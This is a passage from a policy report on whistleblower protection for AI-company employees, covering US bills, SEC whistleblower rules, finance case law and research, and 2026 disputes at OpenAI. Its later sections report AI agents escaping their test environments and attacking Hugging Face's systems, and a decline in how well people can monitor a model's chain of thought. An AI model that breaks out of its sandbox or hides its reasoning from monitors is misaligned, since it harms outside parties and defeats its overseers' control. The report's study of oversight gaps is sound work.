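The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add AI to those subjects. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it the strongest federal proposal. An employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to identify a broken law. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration through agreements signed in advance.

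The phrase comes from the law that protects federal government staff. Courts applying it have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. An engineer who reported that 50 changes a week had no human approval would probably also need to explain what might go wrong, for example that some of the changes affected the software that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment. But she wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people might die.

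Sayidali and colleagues give a similar example. During cybersecurity tests, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger and warned a government body beforehand.

S. 1792 would do less to protect someone who reports a broken promise that created no obvious danger. It covers security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Ignoring a published framework breaks California law but not necessarily federal law, so employees in California would still need SB 53.

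The bill covers former employees and independent contractors and offers no financial rewards. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but Legal 500 reported on 5 November that it was still pending.

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues present the amendment's protection of contractors as an improvement on the original bill, but Legal 500 and Luskin both say the original bill covers them too. Lawmakers were still working on the final defence bill at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have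 to reintroduce it.

### Bills that could override California's law

Other federal proposals could weaken whistleblower protection in California by removing duties that employees can report their employers for breaching. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models. It also included some whistleblower protections and would have required outside audits of the largest developers twice a year.

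Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. Most of it went into eleven bills that cleared a House committee in July, and the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That act would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

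Section 1102.5 would probably survive federal preemption, because it is a general employment law. But if a federal law cancelled the state duty to follow a published framework, an employee who reported a secretly skipped review might no longer be reporting a violation. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so she would keep her protection if the federal law required companies to follow their frameworks, but might lose it if they only had to write them.

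By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. That version would be less likely to displace SB 53.

*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump also ordered federal agencies that month to identify and challenge "onerous" state rules on AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. But SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The framework's promise of human approval therefore might not apply to an engineer's work on a military contract.

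Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

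## Have protection and rewards in finance produced more and better reports?

Protection and rewards have probably produced more reports, and there is some evidence that the extra reports are useful. The United States protects people who report fraud against investors and, since 2010, has paid some of them large sums. But an engineer who knows that 50 actions a week skip human review can use this system only if her company has also misled investors.

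### Protection, payment and a ban on gagging

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Section 806, reprinted in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, bars listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors from punishing an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

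An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days of her complaint, she can go to a federal court. Her employer can't force the dispute into private arbitration. If she wins, she can get her job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs, but she gets no reward for the report itself.

Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added payment, which works in four steps:

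1. The whistleblower gives the SEC original information before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject.
2. The information helps the SEC to win a case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.
3. The SEC publishes a notice of the case, and she applies for an award.
4. The SEC pays her between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

If the SEC collects $5 million, the whistleblower gets between $500,000 and $1.5 million. She would probably get the full $1.5 million, because the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a presumption in favour of 30% when the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the applicant. If the sanctions come to $900,000, she gets nothing. She also gets nothing if the company can't pay, as happened to one successful applicant in 2025.

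In 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A reviewer who spent a year approving files without reading them could have an award reduced on both grounds.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer. The SEC (2010) proposed that the lawyer verify the client's identity and that whistleblowers submit their information under penalty of perjury. Both conditions were meant to discourage false reports.

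Companies worried that rewards would tempt staff to bypass internal channels. In response, the SEC let employees report internally first. If an employee then contacts the SEC within 120 days, it treats her report as made on the date she reported internally. Reporting internally can also increase her award. Compliance officers and internal auditors, who are the people most likely to have read both the promise and the records, usually can't qualify for an award until 120 days after they raise the matter internally. In the running example, about 860 more actions would skip review in that time.

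SEC Rule 21F-17 says that nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, according to the text published by FindLaw. The first company to pay a penalty under the rule was the engineering firm KBR, which paid $130,000 in a case brought on information from a client of the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline for discussing the investigations without its lawyers' approval, and the SEC didn't need to show that the warning had silenced anyone.

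The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. According to the National Law Review, a federal court in New York has rejected the argument that the SEC lacked the power to write a rule binding every "person". Because the rule is not limited to listed companies, insiders could use it in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI, which was not listed.

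### What two Supreme Court cases changed

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said that it dismissed him in 2014 soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, according to ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules*. He had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he relied on Dodd-Frank, which gives people more time to sue and lets them recover twice their lost pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It held that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect someone from retaliation if they haven't reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

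The ruling gives staff a reason to write to the SEC before they tell their manager, or on the same day. It matters most at private companies, where Sarbanes-Oxley usually doesn't apply. In the table, the employee reasonably believes that her company has misled investors.

| Whom she tells | Listed company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Only her manager | Sarbanes-Oxley protects her | Usually neither law protects her |
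| The SEC, in writing | Both laws protect her, and she may earn an award | Dodd-Frank protects her, and she may earn an award |
| Only the press or a rival | Neither law protects her | Neither law protects her |

A federal appeals court applied the rule in the last row to two Boeing auditors in 2011. They had worked on the company's checks of its computer controls and spoke to a Seattle newspaper about problems with them. Boeing fired both auditors, and the court held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect disclosures to the press.

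The other case concerned a promise of independent human judgement. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to change them, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him $903,300, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an employee must prove that the report was a "contributing factor" in how the employer treated them, but not "retaliatory intent", according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

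Murray won a legal principle that helps others, but more than thirteen years after his dismissal he had still lost his award. In February 2025 the appeals court objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court wrote that the report "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court refused to restore the award that November, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Murray had argued that other courts accept the looser wording, making the appeals court an outlier. The appeals court covers New York, where many financial firms are based.

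### The latest figures

The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 3,000 tips in its first full financial year, which ended on 30 September 2012, and now receives many more a year.

| Financial year | Tips | People awarded money | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | 68 | Nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | More than $60 million |
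| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | More than $158 million |

Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) is the source of the 2026 figures, and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) gives the same award figures. Annual totals vary greatly because one case can make up much of a year's total. In 2023, one person received $279 million.

Part of the growth in tips came from two people, who sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024. Everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* In 2025 the two sent about 12,000 and everyone else sent 15,000, over a third more than everyone else sent in 2024. AI may also explain some of the recent growth. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge of tips to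 it and think some may grow into "compelling" cases. An insider's precise account of an exemption rule may now arrive among thousands of well-written tips from people who have never worked at the company they accuse.

In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one applicant in seven succeeded. Many of those refused had given the SEC nothing it used, so an insider with good evidence should have a better chance than that. But she can't count on when the SEC will decide or how willing it will be to make awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. The SEC then went on to pay 65 people by the following September.

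### Do rewards bring in more reports?

Tip counts alone don't show the effect of rewards, because nobody knows how many people would have come forward without the money. Comparing American health care with other industries gives better evidence. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Health companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can often use this law, while employees in many other industries can't.

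Dyck, Morse and Zingales made this comparison in their study of 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't available. The researchers also found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. The gap is large, but it is based on few health care cases, and health care differs from the other industries in other ways. For example, government investigators look closely at medical bills, so employees may expect someone to take a report seriously.

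*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that people filed more lawsuits under the False Claims Act where federal appeals courts had interpreted it in ways that made suing more attractive to whistleblowers. The government also joined a larger share of the suits. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had mostly been worthless.

Some insiders who reported hidden automation might have had such a claim. The government pays UnitedHealth to run Medicare plans, so a naviHealth employee could have argued that the company was charging for doctors' decisions when software was making them. The argument might have failed, because the company says its doctors made the decisions, and courts ask whether a broken requirement really mattered to the government's decision to pay. Cigna's staff would have had a harder time making this claim where a private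 employer, not the government, paid for the insurance.

Rewards might also prevent misconduct. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to reward laws with companies already subject to such laws in individual states because state pension funds owned their shares. Dodd-Frank changed less for the companies already covered. After 2010, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by an estimated 12% to 22% relative to the others. Berger and Lee had to infer fraud from what came to light and from warning signs in the accounts, so some of the change could reflect better concealment.

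Reports can deter a company even without a reward. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that, for at least two years after employees complained of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley, their companies were less likely than similar ones to misstate their accounts. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended with larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may cause this by bringing better evidence, or they may be more likely to report the worst frauds.

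In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, but much of the research above is more recent. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) cites a 2024 report by RUSI, a British security think tank, which found that rewards increase whistleblowing. In November 2025 the UK tax authority began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax recovered in large cases.

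### What experiments add

In a laboratory, researchers know who broke the rules and who told the truth. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law in a way that benefited the firm and harmed the public. Partial defection is similar, since the firm saves time and outsiders bear the risk. Some participants could earn a reward for reporting, and some knew that other people would judge their choice.

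Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and didn't substantially weaken their other motives. The prospect of being judged made them report more when the public could see the harm, since they expected approval, but less when it couldn't. An engineer who exposes 50 unreviewed payments that all turned out fine has no visible harm to point to, and her colleagues will see the trouble she has caused more easily than the danger she has removed. Money may therefore matter more for her than for a nurse who reports that patients are being hurt.

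In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested two forms of protection in an experiment where employers could misbehave and could dismiss staff, employees could report, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. The more generous form protected an employee if she claimed to believe that her employer had broken the law. The stricter form also required facts to support the claim.

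Generous protection increased both true and false reports. Unproductive employees who expected to lose their jobs could make themselves harder to dismiss by inventing an accusation. Prosecutors then trusted reports less and investigated less often, which weakened the deterrent. The stricter form of protection reduced these problems.

An increase in false reports can reduce the number of true cases an authority finds, even if true reports also increase. Suppose an authority receives 100 true reports and 50 false ones, and has time to check 100 at random. It will find about 67 true cases. If better protection raises the totals to 150 true reports and 200 false ones, the authority will find only about 43.

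The experiment doesn't show that the EU's directive or Sarbanes-Oxley has this effect. Both require reasonable grounds for the belief, so they fall between the two forms tested in the laboratory. Real employees also face risks that a student earning a few euros doesn't. To limit false claims, the SEC can also permanently ban anyone who makes three or more frivolous applications for an award. It banned five people in 2025.

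False reports should be less of a problem when an investigator can quickly check a report by matching payments with approvals. Nominal review leaves no missing approvals in the records, so an employee facing dismissal for slow work could allege it at almost any firm.

### When hidden automation deceives investors

Securities law forbids a company from knowingly or recklessly deceiving investors about facts that matter to them in connection with buying or selling its securities. It has no general rule against removing human review, but a company that says a trained employee approves every high-risk payment may violate this ban on deception if it knows that one in twenty goes through without approval.

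In the best-known recent case about hidden labour, a company hid the use of human workers rather than their removal. Presto Automation sold fast-food chains a voice system for taking drive-through orders. It told investors that its AI removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed help from workers abroad. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that people helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about this and about its earlier use of another company's technology.

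The same legal reasoning would apply to a company that falsely claimed to have human reviewers. But reviewers may never see the actions that bypass them, whereas Presto's order-takers heard the customers and knew their work was being credited to a machine.

Presto also shows how a whistleblower can be right and earn nothing. The SEC imposed no penalty after considering the company's cooperation and poor finances, so there was no money to share. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, well below the $1 million needed for an award.

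Private companies can commit securities fraud too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were making them by hand. Dodd-Frank would have protected a Nate employee who reported this to the SEC, but Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have protected her if she had told only her manager.

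The main difficulty with a promise of human oversight is often that its wording is too general. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued the insurer over statements that it had policies to comply with the rules and took integrity seriously. A federal appeals court held that such statements were too general for investors to rely on. The same would probably be true of "We are committed to responsible human oversight." An investigator could check a more specific promise, such as "a trained employee approves every payment above $100,000."

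The broken promise also has to matter to a reasonable investor. Fifty skipped approvals might not matter if nothing has gone wrong, but they probably would if a customer that brought in 40% of the firm's revenue had a contract that let it leave after a single unapproved payment.

### Human control of trading algorithms

Financial firms already have legal duties to control machines that act faster than people can. In the EU, Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also monitor trading in real time, with systems that raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and assess their own compliance every year. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to markets to maintain risk controls, which the chief executive must certify annually.

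These rules mostly require people to watch and intervene, not to approve each order. A firm could break them by leaving the monitoring desk empty overnight, even if its trading made money. The staff would know, but no well-known case seems to have begun with an employee reporting this. Since the SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities secret, some investigations may have started this way without the public knowing.

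Losses have exposed some of the worst failures. In August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped most of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trader could dismiss a long list of warnings without reading it all, so the human check was little more than a formality. Anyone who used that screen could have reported the weakness before the accident.

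The hedge fund manager Two Sigma had weak controls on its algorithms and put pressure on potential whistleblowers. According to the SEC's findings in January 2025, its employees knew by March 2019 that people could change some of its investment models without proper safeguards. The firm didn't fix this until August 2023, and in the meantime one employee altered more than a dozen models without permission. Its severance agreements also required departing staff to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, which broke Rule 21F-17. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties. A whistleblower who gave the SEC the information behind the case could have earned between $9 million and $27 million, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone did.

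### Limits of the model, and what stock market listings would change

Two Sigma managed other people's money, so a weakness in its models clearly fell under the SEC's authority. But most oversight commitments are made to customers, governments or the public. If a frontier developer promises in its California safety framework that engineers will approve every high-risk change, and then skips approval for 50 a week, the state can seek a penalty. The whistleblower wouldn't earn a share of it, because SB 53 offers no rewards and the SEC's programme doesn't count state civil penalties towards its awards. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't change this. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress wrote its finance laws after disasters and had to improve them over time, and they urge it to act earlier for AI.

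Rewards also depend on an agency that brings large cases. Legal 500 reports that the SEC obtained $1.095 billion in monetary relief in 2026, compared with $8.2 billion in 2024. Fewer than 7% of its 235 stand-alone cases, or at most 16, were against listed companies and their subsidiaries. The SEC says it has recently focused on fraud and harm to investors. The SEC (2026) has also opened an office that uses AI to find anomalies and review documents. That might help it find useful tips, but it wouldn't make a broken safety promise a securities case.

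Press reports in late 2025 described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public. Google, Microsoft and Meta are already listed. Staff at a newly listed developer would mainly gain Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for internal reports. An engineer who told her manager that the company was misleading shareholders about human approval would be protected even if she had not first written to the SEC. As the law is worded, this protection starts once the company has registered its shares or has to file public reports. If she raised the problem while lawyers were still drafting the prospectus, she might not be protected yet, and would be safer reporting to the SEC as well.

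A listing would also produce more statements for insiders to check. A prospectus has to describe the business and its main risks, and investors can sue over important falsehoods in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, such as "we use a range of human and automated safeguards, which may not always be effective". That statement would still be true if the company skipped 50 approvals a week.

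## What has happened when employees of AI companies spoke up?

Since 2024, employees of AI companies have become much more willing to warn the public about the technology they build. Few have reported a specific broken promise, and none of the best-known failures of 2026 seems to have been first revealed by an employee's report. The most relevant warning about weak oversight came from two OpenAI employees, who wrote to executives months before a serious accident, but the executives went ahead with the tests.

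### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

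The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that let OpenAI take back vested equity. OpenAI said it had never done so. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. Other people had presumably seen similar terms before him and kept quiet, since anyone who signed had promised to.

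In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to:

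- stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism by current and former staff
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. Terms like these would probably break the SEC's rule against impeding reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a penalty.

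### What the companies promised afterwards

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and says they may go to the authorities.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy released the same month was more useful for exposing a partial defection. The policy describes the safety measures Anthropic says it will take, and the 2024 version let staff report anonymously if they thought the company was breaking it. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. An engineer who knew that her firm was skipping 50 promised approvals a week would need a channel like this, where she could report the broken promise without having to show that skipping the approvals was dangerous or illegal.

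In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. California has since passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### The warning before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

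They spoke to the newspaper anonymously, but its reporters had seen the emails, so the account doesn't rest on memory alone. The two had noticed a gap in oversight, recognised it as a problem and told people with the power to fix it. Nothing in the reported reply suggests the executives disbelieved them. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

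Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Better records alone might not have prevented the attack, because someone still had to decide that the signs justified stopping the tests.

### Two public resignations

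METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published its investigation of the attack in late August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Within days, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported in September that he had left before his equity vested.

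Coxon's warning was about the industry as a whole, but it had a large effect. Soon afterwards, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of "pacing" the most advanced AI research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and overseen safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay that the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping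 aircraft or reactors safe.

Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, publicly said the core of this criticism was correct. The complaint is serious and comes from someone in a good position to judge, and a company could answer it by hiring such people. But Robinson described a poor safety culture, and a rival couldn't tell from his essay whether OpenAI had broken any particular promise.

### Why three safety researchers lost their jobs

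OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Most accounts describe all three as safety researchers, but *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as two researchers and a programme manager.

Much of their recent work was about whether people can still follow what an AI model is doing. Many models write working notes, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. People can read these notes for signs that a model is planning something harmful, and much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from such notes. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak jointly led a paper that urged developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models this way.

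A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down is harder to oversee, even if the firm employs the same reviewers. In the running example, reviewers could still open all 1,000 files a week but would find less in each to explain why the system proposed an action. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. This seems to be partly because the design passes information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model writes the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the length of the chain of computing steps in Astra was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023.

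OpenAI published the decline, so it was not a secret removal of oversight. The three researchers wanted companies to commit to going no further in this direction.

#### Their contacts with outsiders

Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

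Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. People at the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

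On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that Signal chats with Greenblatt on some of the phones were set to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

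By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says it cited the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says it told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the only reason it gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruitment work and never removed it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

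All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

#### The letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They urged the company to keep its recent promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

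They wrote that Korbak had believed he was following company policy, and that OpenAI was still working out its procedures at the time. They added that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In his own post, Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond anything the letter mentioned. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter about monitoring. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI also said the three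 had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct".

#### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It also hasn't explained the further breach of trust or said whether it found The Information's source.

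OpenAI had good reason to investigate, because a newspaper had printed what looked like details of a secret design. Employers also often avoid publishing personnel findings, even when those findings would support them. But OpenAI's public comments don't fit easily with the explanations the researchers say they received. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved app but was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. It may therefore have objected to something Wang did with that access, but it hasn't said what.

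The deleted messages make the dispute harder to settle because, if no copies exist, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They can protect an insider's contacts, but they can also erase the best evidence in her defence.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was a security warning he had sent to the board. People who already distrust OpenAI can cite his case, which makes the new allegations more plausible but isn't evidence of what Wang, Korbak or Balesni did. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said on the day the story broke that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. Wang,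 Korbak and Balesni had not given public accounts at that point.

A lawsuit could reveal much more. If a court accepted that the employees had reported a catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 might protect them, and OpenAI might have to hand over the records of its investigation.

#### Developments since

Some of what the researchers asked for has happened. On 22 October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. This is some evidence against the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to exclude outsiders, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

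A week later, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They complained that OpenAI had left the two employees' earlier warnings out of its reply to a previous letter from Casar. Without a leak, a member of Congress who asks a company what its staff have reported may not notice that the answer is incomplete.

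On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says it acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and that the suit singles it out for a problem all the main AI laboratories face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. No court has ruled on these claims. If the case proceeds, the state could demand the two employees' warning emails and the replies.

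### How the failures of 2026 came to light

The table shows how four of the year's failures became known and how long that took, counting from the incident or, for a group of incidents, from the earliest.

| Failure | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
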